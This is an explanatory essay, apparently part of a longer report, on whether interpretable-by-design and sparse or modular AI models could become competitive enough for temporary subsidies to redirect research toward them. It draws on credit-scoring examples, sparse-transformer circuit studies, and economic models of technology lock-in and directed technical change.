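# Whether interpretable-by-design and modular AI models can become competitive enough to tip research

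## What are interpretable-by-design models, and what would it mean to tip research toward them?

An interpretable-by-design model is a machine-learning model that computes its predictions through parts a person can read, so the computation itself is the explanation. The short scoring tables that doctors and lenders have used for decades are examples, as are a handful of experimental language models. Most current AI systems are instead large neural networks trained to predict well, and anyone who wants to know how one reached an answer has to investigate afterwards. Some researchers hope that a period of outside support could make interpretable models good enough for research to keep moving toward them after the support ends, though whether that could happen depends partly on economics.

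### One loan application, two models

Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *FasterRisk*, present an algorithm that learns scoring tables from data. One of their tables estimates the risk that a loan applicant will default. They fitted it to records from FICO, the American credit-scoring company, and the whole model is five lines long:

| If this is true of the applicant | Points |
|---|---|
| Outside risk estimate is 79 or lower (higher is safer) | +3 |
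| Outside risk estimate is 70 or lower | +3 |
| 12 or fewer accounts in good standing | +2 |
| Zero months since the last credit inquiry, or date missing | +2 |
| Date of the last credit inquiry is missing | −4 |

The lender adds up the points and looks up the risk: 3 points mean 32.0%, 4 points 40.7%, 5 points 50.0%, 8 points 75.5% and 10 points 86.8%. Take an applicant with an outside estimate of 65, ten accounts in good standing and an inquiry this month. That makes 10 points, and a lender who refuses everyone above 50% will refuse this loan. The applicant can see exactly why, and can also see what would help. Three more good accounts would bring the score down to 8, which is still a refusal. An outside estimate of 80 would bring it down to 4, which is a loan. (The table has its limits. The outside estimate is itself the output of somebody else's model, and nothing in these five lines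 opens that one up.)

Now suppose the lender uses a neural network. The network multiplies the same facts by thousands of learned numbers, mixes the results over several layers, and produces a risk of, say, 87%, so the lender can't point to one line as the reason for a denial. US rules entitle the applicant to specific reasons, so the lender runs a second tool on the finished network. One such tool searches for the smallest change that would have reversed the decision, such as $1,000 less debt. Another takes the gap between this applicant's score and the scores of people who passed, and divides it among the applicant's characteristics.

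The trouble with dividing up the gap is that the result depends on which people one picks. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated an applicant who had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of the available revolving credit. Against a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed, the delinquency made the largest contribution to the gap. Against narrow passers with more similar delinquency histories, who used 27% of their credit on average, the leading factor was credit use. Neither the applicant nor the model had changed. (Their model was a collection of decision trees, but lenders can run this kind of attribution on a neural network too.)

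Which line of a scoring table mattered most also depends on whom the applicant is compared with. But anyone who has the table can see all five lines and redo the comparison, whereas an applicant assessed by the network gets one ranking and no way to check it.

### Explained afterwards, or readable from the start

A black box is a model whose computation people cannot follow. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, distinguishes models that are too complicated for anyone to comprehend from models whose owners keep them secret. Deep neural networks are too complicated. COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, is secret, and Rudin thinks it would be interpretable if its owner published it. Secrecy also harms the people being scored. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial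 Lending*, describe credit-score notices that praise a person for using little credit and warn the same person that having few open accounts looks risky, so the person can't tell whether to open another. Publishing the model would fix that, so complexity is the harder problem.

Post-hoc interpretability means applying tools to an already trained model to explain what it does. The $1,000 message is one example. Another is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to detect from a network's internal activity whether, say, a sentence is about sport. Rudin objects that an explanation that matched the model perfectly would be the model, so any separate explanation must be wrong somewhere. But an imperfect explanation can still be useful, just as a road map that leaves out most of the landscape still gets people home. And some post-hoc methods build no separate model; they change something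 inside the network and observe how the output changes. In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) grant that such interventions are more faithful, but find the results so fine-grained that they are difficult to combine into an account of the whole model.

They use a causal criterion, under which a model is interpretable by design if its readable parts lie on the path from input to output, so that changing one of them directly changes the output. The scoring table meets this criterion, but a probe does not, because it can detect information about sport that the network carries but never uses.

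*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), from Guide Labs, a company that builds such models, gives a stricter definition with five conditions. The parts that an explanation names must take part in the computation. The explanation must predict the effect of a change before anyone makes it, to within a stated tolerance ξ: |actual effect − predicted effect| ≤ ξ, where both effects are measured in the model's raw output score. Training must have prepared the model for that kind of change. The human label on each part must be accurate. The named parts must account for at least a stated share of the prediction, and the developer must report the rest.

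The five-line table meets all this with a tolerance of zero and a share of 100%. Each point multiplies any applicant's odds of default by about 1.46, so anyone can work out the effect of a change in advance. Steerling-8B, Guide Labs' language model with 8 billion parameters, passes its internal state through a concept bottleneck, a layer of labelled, human-readable concepts, just before it chooses its next words. A user can see how much "state elections" contributed to the output, but not how the layers underneath arrived at that concept, and Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim the entire model is understandable. Interpretability by design therefore comes in degrees, and a figure for how much it reduces performance means little unless one knows how much of the model became readable.

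### Why ordinary language models are hard to read

Nearly all leading language models are transformers. A transformer takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step lets every position draw information from earlier positions, and a second step transforms each list using many simple units called neurons. The model then assigns a probability to every possible next token. Developers train it by running it on enormous amounts of text and adjusting its weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another, so that the tokens that actually come next get higher probabilities. This lowers the loss, the average of −log p over all tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. For a single token, −log p is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 0.11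 when p is 0.9.

Lower loss generally brings broader ability, and the dependable way to lower loss is to train a model with more weights on more text. Every token has to pass through the weights, so the amount of arithmetic, called compute, grows roughly with the number of weights times the number of tokens. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* also lists better algorithms and better data as sources of progress, and heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* adds that developers increasingly find their gains in refinements after the main training run. Still, if an interpretable design needs more compute than an ordinary one to reach the same loss, it will be the weaker model when both use the same compute.

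An ordinary transformer is dense, meaning that almost all of its weights are nonzero, so a neuron typically takes input from every number in its input list. Researchers suspect that this leads to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A single neuron might then respond to both French text and opening brackets, and a researcher who sees it active cannot tell which of the two caused it.

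One way to make a network easier to interpret is weight sparsity, which forces most of its connection weights to be zero. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small models on Python code with as few as one weight in a thousand nonzero. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be interpreted individually, far more than in dense models. Activation sparsity instead limits how many units can be active on any one input, regardless of how many connections they have. The OpenAI models also had mild activation sparsity, with one unit in four active.

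The OpenAI team wanted to find circuits. A circuit is the small part of a network that carries out one identifiable task, such as closing a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In their model, one early neuron is active on any quotation mark, and another is positive on double marks and negative on single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, which determines the closing mark. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. To check such circuits, the team froze everything outside them at its average activity, and the model could still do the tasks. Deleting the few nodes inside them badly damaged performance.

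Understanding a circuit this exactly lets people predict failures. Another of the circuits tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a bracket signal over the text so far. The team correctly predicted that a long list would dilute the average and lead the model to close the brackets wrongly. Long lists also caused this error in dense models of similar ability.

Another approach is modularity, which divides a network into blocks that do separate jobs. The most common form is the mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many blocks. Developers adopted it mainly to make models larger while keeping the computation manageable. They normally train the router to spread the load evenly, so an "expert" may not have a job that a person could name.

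### Winning a market, matching the frontier, and tipping

Research tips toward interpretable models if work on them keeps attracting people and money after subsidies end. Arguments for interpretable models often confuse this with two other goals, winning a particular market and matching the frontier, meaning the most capable models of the day.

Scoring tables have long been widely used, but that did not pull research toward interpretable models. Liu and colleagues call them arguably the most popular predictive models for high-stakes decisions of the past century, and they remain standard in medicine and criminal justice. Yet Rudin complains that researchers now learn deep learning instead of interpretable methods.

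An interpretable model that matches the frontier might not be enough to tip research. Suppose a government paid for one interpretable language model as good as the best dense one. If chips, software and job openings all still favoured dense networks, the next researcher would presumably choose a dense network, and the subsidized model would soon be out of date. But research could also tip toward interpretable models that start out somewhat worse, if buyers will pay for interpretability or if those models improve faster than dense ones.

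### The case for tipping research, and the case against

The hope that temporary support would be enough rests on four premises:

1. Interpretable models already match black boxes somewhere.
2. Where they do not, research can shrink the gap.
3. Temporary support can pay for that research.
4. Once the gap has shrunk, the gain sustains itself.

To show that interpretable models can already compete, advocates point to data in rows and columns with meaningful features, like the loan records above, where Rudin finds that simple models often do as well as complex ones. This is a start, but it doesn't show that the same is possible for language models, whose internal numbers, unlike the columns of a loan record, mean nothing to a person before training begins. The claim that research can shrink the gap elsewhere therefore needs separate evidence. Some exists already. The OpenAI team found that larger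 sparse models improved the trade-off between ability and readability, and Guide Labs reports that the penalty for interpretability stays constant as its models grow.

Whether the research gets funded depends on how much money it needs and who is willing to pay. The premise that the gain would then sustain itself looks weakest at first, because so much existing investment favors black boxes. *Interpretable (not just posthoc-explainable) medical claims modeling for discharge placement* argues that this massive investment is one reason firms market post-hoc explanations as an alternative to interpretable models. The whole argument also needs all four of its premises to hold. Someone who gave each a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, would give the whole argument about a 24% chance.

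Opponents can raise two objections. The first is that requiring interpretability permanently limits capability. There is reason to expect some loss, because interpretable models are a subset of all models, and a good enough search over all models can never do worse than a search over the subset. So far, interpretable designs have typically underperformed black boxes on large, complex tasks, according to *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports that many attempts to make a network's activity readable fell short on performance and also let superposition back in, so the activity was still not fully readable. Even the OpenAI team, who built the sparse models and think larger ones would be scientifically valuable, call them "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities".

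The other objection is that the money would do more good elsewhere. People already rely on dense models, and *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) argues that explanation tools can help developers fix bugs and respond quickly to new failures in trained models. Developers can apply such tools to each new frontier model, while an interpretable competitor has to catch up again every few months and protects nobody unless it is deployed.

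The strength of this second objection depends on how well the tools work. Madsen and colleagues, who have a rival product to promote, stress the weaknesses of the sparse autoencoder, a popular tool that breaks a network's activity down into separate features. For example, two runs from different random starting points yield different features. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) identifies the field's central open question as whether explanation techniques that work on small systems will scale to frontier models. It suggests that interpretable-by-design models may be the more practical route if their constraints do not substantially harm capability.

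The two investments also overlap. The OpenAI team has trained sparse models alongside an existing dense one, with simple mappings, or "bridges", that translate activity between each sparse model and the dense one, so that people can study the sparse model to learn about the dense one. The results are preliminary, but if the method works at larger sizes, some of the money spent on interpretable models would be useful even if those models never become competitive.

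## When does temporary support redirect research for good?

Economists have studied when gains made with temporary support last after the support ends, mostly for engines and energy. They first asked why buyers get stuck with one technology, and later why researchers do too.

### How buyers get stuck

A technology has increasing returns if each user gains more from it the more people have already adopted it, for instance because its makers learn from experience. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, worked out what happens when two such technologies compete. (A journal published the final version in 1989. IIASA, the research institute where Arthur wrote it, counts six years and 14 rewrites.)

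In the model, buyers arrive one at a time, in random order, and each chooses technology A or technology B for good. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B. A buyer's payoff from a technology is a starting value plus a bonus for every earlier adopter:

payoff = starting value + bonus × number of earlier adopters

Suppose fans of technology A value it at 10 and technology B at 6, fans of B do the reverse, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 to its value. At first everyone buys their favourite, so A's lead rises or falls by one at random with each purchase. Eventually one technology gets five ahead. If it is A, even B's fans now do better with A, since 6 + 5 is more than 10. From then on everyone buys A, and its lead only grows. This is lock-in, a state in which past investment makes the leading technology the best choice for each new investor, whatever its merits.

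Suppose a government wants B back after A's lead has reached 50. Paying each buyer of B a subsidy of 10 achieves nothing, because B's fans would still be 36 better off with A. A subsidy of 55 persuades everyone to buy B. After 55 purchases B is five ahead, and the government can stop paying because even A's fans now prefer B. Arthur reaches the same conclusion in general terms: small subsidies do not bring an excluded technology back, while large ones shift the whole market to it and drive out the leader. Waiting makes the switch more expensive, because every extra buyer of A raises the necessary subsidy by 1 and adds one more purchase to subsidize.

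Nuclear power may have tipped this way. Cowan (1990) argues in *Nuclear Power Reactors* that light-water reactors dominate the market even though people consider them inferior to other designs. The abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear power reactors* (2011), attributes this largely to the US Navy, which adopted light water early for submarines and developed it heavily. By the time other designs were ready for the civilian market, light water was entrenched. So one determined buyer can redirect an industry for decades, even if the technology it backs isn't the best.

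Arthur's result depends on payoffs that keep rising with adoption. Arthur notes that if learning stops and the payoffs level off at different heights, the two technologies may end up sharing the market. One technology can also lose the market entirely. Suppose A has already levelled off at 100 for every buyer, and B can never get above 80. However long a government subsidized B, buyers would return to A once the subsidy ended.

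### How researchers choose what to work on

In Arthur's model, technologies get better as people adopt them, and nobody does research. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) added scientists who choose what to improve. Its model economy makes a final product from a clean input and a dirty one, such as renewable and fossil energy. In each period, each scientist picks the sector where they expect the larger profit and tries to improve a machine there. A scientist who succeeds makes the machine better by a fixed percentage and gets a one-period monopoly on it.

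That profit depends partly on price. If the clean input is scarce and expensive, a machine that helps make it is worth more, which favours the backward sector. Market size matters too, since a sector with more workers buys more machines. The last influence is the existing level of technology. An improvement of 10% adds more to a good machine than to a poor one, so it pays to build on what is already advanced. Acemoglu and colleagues multiply these together:

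relative profit = H × P^(1/(1−α)) × L × A

Every letter on the right except α is a ratio of clean to dirty. H is the ratio of the chances that a research project succeeds, P of input prices, L of the numbers of workers and A of technology levels. The number α measures how much production relies on machines, and Acemoglu and colleagues set it at one third.

Prices and employment themselves depend on technology, because a sector with better machines sells more cheaply and attracts more customers. How many more depends on the elasticity of substitution, ε. If the relative price of one input rises by 1%, buyers cut their relative purchases of it by about ε%. Solving for prices and employment leaves a much shorter formula (it drops a small term for progress made within the current period):

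relative profit ≈ H × A^(−φ), where φ = (1 − α)(1 − ε)

When ε is above 1, the inputs are substitutes. Then φ is negative, the exponent −φ is positive, and the sector with better technology offers the better return on research. Its lower price reduces that return, but the price also attracts more customers, and the larger market raises the return by more. When ε is below 1, buyers need both inputs together and the less advanced one becomes an expensive bottleneck, so research moves to it without any support.

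### A rival one tenth as productive

If a rival technology is one tenth as productive as the leader, with α = 1/3, ε = 3 and equal chances of success in research, then φ = (2/3) × (−2) = −4/3. Research on the rival is then 0.1^(4/3), or about 0.046, times as profitable as research on the leader, so its return has to rise about 22-fold to attract scientists. The inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for AI.

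The 22 comes from the longer formula. The rival's product costs 4.6 times as much as the leader's, which makes the price term 10. The technology term is 1/10, so the two cancel exactly. That leaves market size, and the leading sector employs about 22 workers for every one in the rival sector. The ratio of the two sectors' sales is the same, so in this model you can calculate the hurdle from sales figures without measuring the technology.

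The hurdle is extremely sensitive to ε:

| Elasticity of substitution (ε) | Necessary rise in return if the rival is half as productive | Necessary rise if it is one tenth as productive |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.3-fold | 2.2-fold |
| 2 | 1.6-fold | 4.6-fold |
| 3 | 2.5-fold | 22-fold |
| 5 | 6.3-fold | 464-fold |
| 10 | 64-fold | 1,000,000-fold |

Acemoglu and colleagues ran simulations with ε at 3 and at 10, and said that estimating its true value was beyond their scope. The best subsidy in their simulations was smaller and shorter at 10 than at 3, although one might expect a subsidy to be hopeless at 10. The reason is that they inferred the technology gap from how much of each kind of energy the world was buying. At a higher ε, customers switch more readily to the better product, so if some still buy the worse one, it can't be much worse.

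Hourcade, Pottier and Espagne (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change: Comment*, call the chosen elasticities unrealistic and find that more realistic parameters lead to very different results. They also deny that the simulations support the original paper's claim that climate policy need reduce long-run growth only slightly, if at all. This criticism doesn't refute the logic of tipping, but anyone who applies the model to AI should distrust exact figures. In that setting, ε describes how readily a company would switch from one language model to another over a small difference in quality, and guessing 5 instead of 3 changes the answer by a factor of 20.

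Another criticism concerns the small term dropped above. When ε is high, research on the rival becomes more profitable if other scientists move to it in the same period. The same subsidy can then result in either everybody staying put or everybody moving. In *A comment on innovation in The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, Wiskich (2019) points out that the original framework gives no reason for picking one of these outcomes. Wiskich justifies one of the all-or-nothing outcomes that Acemoglu and colleagues used, which yields a lower bound on the necessary subsidy. In a later paper, *A comment on innovation with multiple equilibria*, Wiskich finds that different ways of choosing can give substantially different results at high elasticities. In practice, too, a young researcher choosing a topic cares a lot about where everybody else is going.

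### What happens when the subsidy stops

While a large enough subsidy lasts, all the scientists in the model work on clean technology, so it improves every period and dirty technology stands still. Once the clean sector has roughly caught up, clean research is more profitable even without support, and the government can withdraw the subsidy. This works whenever ε is above 1.

Closing a technology gap can take a long time. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that technology improves by 2% a year, and at that rate closing a tenfold gap would take about 116 years. If the lagging technology doubled every year while the leading one did not improve, it would take a little over three years.

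The paper's best-known result is about whether temporary support also prevents an environmental disaster. It does if the environment starts in good enough shape and the inputs are strong substitutes, meaning that ε is at least 1/(1 − α), which is 1.5 when α is one third. It fails if they are weak substitutes, with ε between 1 and 1.5. Scientists still stay in the clean sector for good in the weak case, but demand for the dirty input keeps growing with the economy. With ε at 1.2 and clean technology improving by 2% a year, dirty production grows by about 0.4% a year.

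AI research can tip toward interpretable models only if they are substitutes for black boxes. They must be strong substitutes if black boxes are also to fall out of use; otherwise, permanent rules are needed as well.

The subsidy also works in the model because it moves all the scientists out of the leading sector. Each sector's progress depends on its share of the scientists. Suppose a smaller programme hired a fifth of them to work on the rival and the rest stayed in the leading sector. With equal chances of success, the rival would improve a quarter as fast as the leader, and the gap would widen for as long as the programme ran. A grant programme for interpretable models that leaves most of the field working on dense networks looks much more like this smaller programme than like the subsidy. To close the gap, interpretable research would have to be unusually productive or borrow ideas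 from research on dense networks.

Delay makes redirecting research harder here too, because the lead that the rival has to make up grows with every period of waiting. In the simulation with ε at 10 and a very low discount rate (0.1% a year), delaying the policy by ten years did as much harm as cutting everyone's consumption by 8.5%.

### Clean and dirty car patents

In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016) used the car industry to test whether researchers respond to prices and build on their own past work. They followed 3,412 companies and individual inventors from 1986 to 2005, counting patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean and patents on internal combustion engines as dirty. To leave out trivial inventions, they included only those patented in all of Europe, Japan and the United States.

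One study examined how expensive fuel affects invention. Fuel prices differ between countries mainly because taxes do, and a firm cares most about prices in the countries where it expects to sell. The study therefore gave each firm its own fuel price, an average of national prices weighted by where the firm had filed patents between 1965 and 1985, before the study period began. For a firm with 20 patents in the United States and 10 in Germany, the American price would get two thirds of the weight and the German price one third, before an adjustment for the size of each economy.

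A 10% higher fuel price was associated with about 10% more clean patents and 6% fewer dirty ones. A firm with a 10% larger stock of its own dirty patents later filed about 5.6% more dirty patents, but only 1.4% more clean ones. Invention by other firms in the countries where a firm's inventors worked also mattered. When those firms produced 10% more clean invention, the firm filed 2.7% more clean patents, and when they produced 10% more dirty invention, it filed 1.7% fewer clean patents. The theory depends on these feedbacks. The estimates depend somewhat on method. One alternative statistical technique gave a much smaller effect of fuel prices on clean patents, too uncertain to distinguish from zero, though Aghion and colleagues argue that its assumptions don't suit their data.

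Public subsidies for clean transport research had a less encouraging record. They had no significant effect on clean patents but were associated with more patents on fuel-efficient combustion engines. Aghion and colleagues explain that most of the money was for energy efficiency.

They then used their estimates to project the two stocks of patents forward. At 2005 fuel prices, clean patents would not catch up with dirty ones until well after 2030. With prices 40% higher, they would catch up in 2020. The same price rise had much less effect when the influence of past patents was removed from the projection. This suggests that the feedback that protects the leading technology also amplifies support strong enough to overcome it. The study gives good reason to think that incentives can redirect research, but because the projected price rise was permanent, it does not test whether firms would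 have stayed with clean cars after fuel became cheap again.

### Solar panels

Solar power comes closer to such a test. From 2000, Germany guaranteed the owners of new solar panels an above-market price for their electricity for 20 years, and it offered later buyers less as panels got cheaper. Japan had subsidized rooftop panels before that, and Spain, Italy, China and many American states also had programmes. The price of panels fell by roughly a fifth each time the world's cumulative production doubled. After inflation, a watt of capacity cost around $100 in the mid-1970s and well under $1 by 2020. In sunny places, developers now build solar farms without subsidies because nothing else is cheaper.

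Germany's support for solar power is about as good an example of successful temporary support as exists, but it wasn't an experiment. Production and price affect each other, since lower prices also increase sales, and nobody can observe what would have happened without Germany's support. Solar manufacturers could also draw on the chip industry's decades of work on silicon.

Solar had two advantages that a new kind of AI model may lack. First, electricity from a panel is the same product as electricity from a coal plant, at least while the sun shines. (Acemoglu and colleagues expect renewable and fossil energy to be highly substitutable, provided that people can store and transport renewable energy efficiently.) Second, solar cost more than coal because manufacturers had made so few panels, and no physical limit required it to stay more expensive.

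### Is the interpretable model late, or handicapped?

An interpretable model might perform worse than a black box because few people have worked on it, or because interpretability itself uses capacity that could have gone into performance. Research can close the first kind of gap but not the second, so whether temporary support can be enough depends on which kind it is.

Suppose an AI model's productivity is know-how multiplied by k, where k is the fraction of performance that remains when the model must be readable. A pure lag means having less know-how than the leader with k = 1, while a pure fixed penalty means having equal know-how with k below 1. Oddly, in the energy model as written, temporary support could overcome even a fixed penalty. If k were one half, scientists would need twice the leader's know-how to catch up, and they could build it because the leader's know-how doesn't grow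 in the meantime.

That escape requires know-how to stay in its own sector. Acemoglu and colleagues think it mostly does in energy, since a better oil well does not improve a solar panel. Know-how spreads much more easily between sectors in AI. OpenAI's sparse models are also transformers, and a better dataset or training method will often help both interpretable and opaque models. If ideas spread until both sides have the same know-how, k is the only difference left, and the relative return on interpretable research settles at k^(−φ). With k at one half and α at one third, that return would need a permanent 2.5-fold boost to reach 1 when ε is 3, and a permanent 64-fold boost when ε is 10. With k at 0.9, the boosts shrink to about 1.15-fold and 1.9-fold.

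Where ideas spread freely, temporary support can redirect research for good if interpretable models are only lagging behind, but not if they carry a fixed penalty. Research on them might still survive a small penalty if some buyers will permanently pay extra for interpretability. If the penalty is large, researchers would leave when the funding ended.

The early evidence on which kind of gap it is does not settle much. The constant penalty that Guide Labs reports is good news about size, since it could have grown with the model. But it is also what a fixed handicap would look like. Tests of that sort hold the design still and change the scale, whereas the question for a funder is what happens when people improve the design. (How to measure the penalty in compute is a problem of its own.)

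A neglected design can inherit much of what the rest of the field discovers, so part of its lag may close without dedicated funding. Acemoglu and colleagues say that their results still hold with some sharing between sectors, as long as the clean sector, once far enough ahead, can keep advancing mainly on its own knowledge. For interpretable models to meet that condition, discoveries about readable structure would have to improve the next readable model more than the next dense one. That could happen if, for example, reading a circuit showed developers how to repair it, because readable models might then improve in ways that developers couldn't reproduce in dense ones. But developers might also be able to apply every such lesson to the next dense model.

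Acemoglu and colleagues also consider an economy with only one kind of machine, which scientists can make either more productive or less polluting. Subsidies for cleaner machines have to be permanent in this economy, and they slow growth because they pull scientists away from raising productivity. Cleaner machines here make the existing technology less harmful instead of replacing it. Post-hoc interpretability is similar, because a good tool for explaining a dense network makes that network safer to use and so more attractive to buy. Such tools may well be worth the money, but they won't tip research towards models that are readable by design. Funding for "interpretability" in general may end up supporting these tools instead of those models, just as the car subsidies went into better combustion engines.

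A bank that pays for an interpretable model benefits directly because it can explain its refusals. But if a hidden flaw in a language model injures people who never bought it, the model's price doesn't reflect their losses, and developers have too little reason to prefer a model in which someone could have found the flaw. Pollution also harms people outside the sale, and Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that it calls for a tax on the damage as well as a subsidy for clean research. In one of their simulations, the tax had to start 40 times higher when used without the subsidy. By analogy, research grants could address the shortage of know-how about interpretable models, while liability or safety rules could make developers bear more of the cost of opaque ones. When clean and dirty production are strong substitutes, the best carbon tax eventually falls to zero because dirty production dies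 out. If interpretability carries a fixed penalty, opaque models will not die out without intervention, and the rules would have to stay.

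## Do interpretable models match black boxes on tabular data, and why?

Advocates of interpretable models have their best evidence on tabular data, such as loan applications or patient records arranged in rows and columns with named features. Interpretable models should be more likely to match black boxes on this kind of data than on any other.

The best-known argument that interpretable models can match black boxes is Rudin's (2018) *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High-Stakes Decisions*, an early version of a 2019 journal article. Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. For structured data with meaningful features, Rudin writes, "there is often no significant difference in performance" between complex classifiers, such as deep neural networks, and much simpler ones, such as logistic regression, after preprocessing.

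The qualifications matter. "Often" allows for exceptions. A meaningful feature tells a person something by itself, like "months since the last missed payment" and unlike the brightness of one pixel. Preprocessing can take a lot of work, some of which a black box might have done on its own.

The statistician Leo Breiman argued in 2001 that "accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods." He gave decision trees, which reach a prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions, an A+ for interpretability but only a B for prediction. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, replies that Breiman was grading CART, a 1984 algorithm that picks one question at a time and never checks whether a better tree of the same size exists. Newer algorithms search for the best small tree, and Rudin reports that they find accurate ones within seconds or minutes,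 even on large datasets. Breiman's other simple models were linear. A linear model of reoffending has to treat each extra year of age as changing the risk by the same amount, but the risk actually falls with age and then levels off, which a model can capture with a curve.

Rudin's view comes partly from work on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York City, using electrical records that went back to the nineteenth century. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. But the power engineers could read the simple models and point out mistakes in the data, and correcting those mistakes improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did. Benchmarks hold the data fixed, so they don't measure this advantage.

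### How the models reach a prediction

A scoring system, such as the five-line loan table, adds up whole-number points and converts the total into a risk. Logistic regression does the same with decimals: it multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. A generalized additive model (GAM) replaces each weight with a curve. Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, give the general form, which for a yes-or-no outcome becomes:

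log(p / (1 − p)) = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + a few terms for combinations of features

Here p is the predicted probability, β is a constant, and each f is a curve that turns one feature into points. Chen and colleagues trained a lending model with curves made of flat steps. This is the curve for the outside risk estimate (higher is safer):

| Outside risk estimate | Points |
|---|---|
| Below 64 | +1.799 |
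| 64 to 70 | +1.017 |
| 71 to 75 | +0.269 |
| 76 to 80 | −0.326 |
| 81 or above | −1.094 |

An applicant with an estimate of 65 gets 1.017 points. Suppose, for illustration, that the constant and all the other curves add up to −0.6 for this applicant. The total is 0.417, and the probability of default is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.417)), or about 60%. If the estimate rose to 80, the total would be −0.926 and the risk about 28%. The same rise would lower any applicant's total by 1.343 points, whatever else is in their file. This makes the model easy to read, but a sum of single-feature curves cannot represent a case in which a low estimate matters only for people with short credit histories. The model would need a term that depends on both features to represent that.

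(The full lending model has one more layer. It sorts 23 features into ten groups, such as delinquency and length of credit history, and calculates a separate risk from each group. Then it takes a weighted sum of the ten risks and converts that into the final probability.)

An explainable boosting machine, or EBM, is a GAM that builds its curves from small decision trees. The algorithm cycles through the features many times. At each feature, it fits a small tree to the model's remaining errors, using only that feature, and adds a fraction of the tree's output to the model. It combines each feature's trees into one curve. It can then add terms for a few pairs of features, each of which people can draw as a heat map. XGBoost, CatBoost and LightGBM, the black boxes that have long led on tabular data, also add up trees that correct one another's errors. But each of their trees can use many features,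 so nobody can separate the total into a handful of plots.

### Loans and reoffending

In 2018 FICO released about 10,000 applications for home equity credit lines and challenged researchers to build an explainable model that predicts which applicants would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. Chen and colleagues compared their interpretable model with various black boxes, repeatedly training on nine tenths of the data and testing on the rest. Their model was right 73.8% of the time, against about 73% for the best black boxes.

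They also measured the AUC, which is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen defaulter than to a randomly chosen person who repaid. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. They tested most models twice, once on the original features and once after cutting each feature into steps like those in the table above:

| Model | AUC, original features | AUC, features cut into steps |
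|---|---|---|
| Two-layer additive model (interpretable) | – | 0.806 |
| Single-layer additive model (interpretable) | – | 0.805 |
| Logistic regression | 0.771 | 0.801 |
| XGBoost | 0.782 | 0.800 |
| Neural network, two layers | 0.750 | 0.800 |
| Random forest (an average of many trees) | 0.744 | 0.757 |

The top five models perform almost equally well, and the differences among them are much smaller than the variation from one test set to the next. But preprocessing accounts for much of this similarity. XGBoost beat logistic regression by 0.011 on the original features, and the lead disappeared once Chen and colleagues divided the features into bins, using the cut-offs that best separated defaulters from everyone else. Preprocessing is therefore an essential part of the method, as Rudin's phrase "after preprocessing" indicates.

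The dataset also suits simple models. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), the team's competition entry, notes that each of the 23 features is interpretable and that one of them, the outside risk estimate, already summarizes other risk markers. The team won a recognition award, but FICO scored the winning entry on how useful its explanations were, so the award is little evidence of accuracy.

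In *Combining Machine Learning with Credit Risk Scorecards*, FICO describes testing one of its scorecards against a large collection of trees and finding that the scorecard was losing a significant amount of predictive power. But elsewhere FICO reports that highly predictive credit models don't need to be black boxes, and describes building transparent ones out of additive models. Both findings can be true if the old scorecard was not the best transparent model available, which is also Rudin's reply to Breiman.

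For reoffending, Rudin compares COMPAS, the secret tool that US courts use, with three rules that an algorithm called CORELS learned from data. The rules predict an arrest within two years if the person is

- a man aged 18 to 20,
- or aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences,
- or anyone with more than three priors.

They predict no arrest for everyone else. They therefore predict arrest for a 30-year-old with five priors but not for a 22-year-old with one. COMPAS may use more than 130 factors, yet its rates of true and false positives were similar to theirs on records from Broward County, Florida.

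This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks that interpretable models match the best black boxes. Rudin points out that experts designed COMPAS by hand, without any standard machine-learning algorithm, so the three rules matched an expensive commercial product that might not have been very good. Better evidence comes from studies Rudin cites, which tried many machine-learning methods and several definitions of reoffending and found roughly equal accuracy. Courts kept using COMPAS anyway. Rudin attributes this to the lack of a business model for selling three rules that anyone can copy, so matching a black box is not enough to win a market.

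### Larger comparisons

Researchers who introduce a model usually choose the datasets and the models they compare it with, and they may tune their own model more carefully. Benchmarks with hundreds of datasets reduce this problem, but few of them include many interpretable models.

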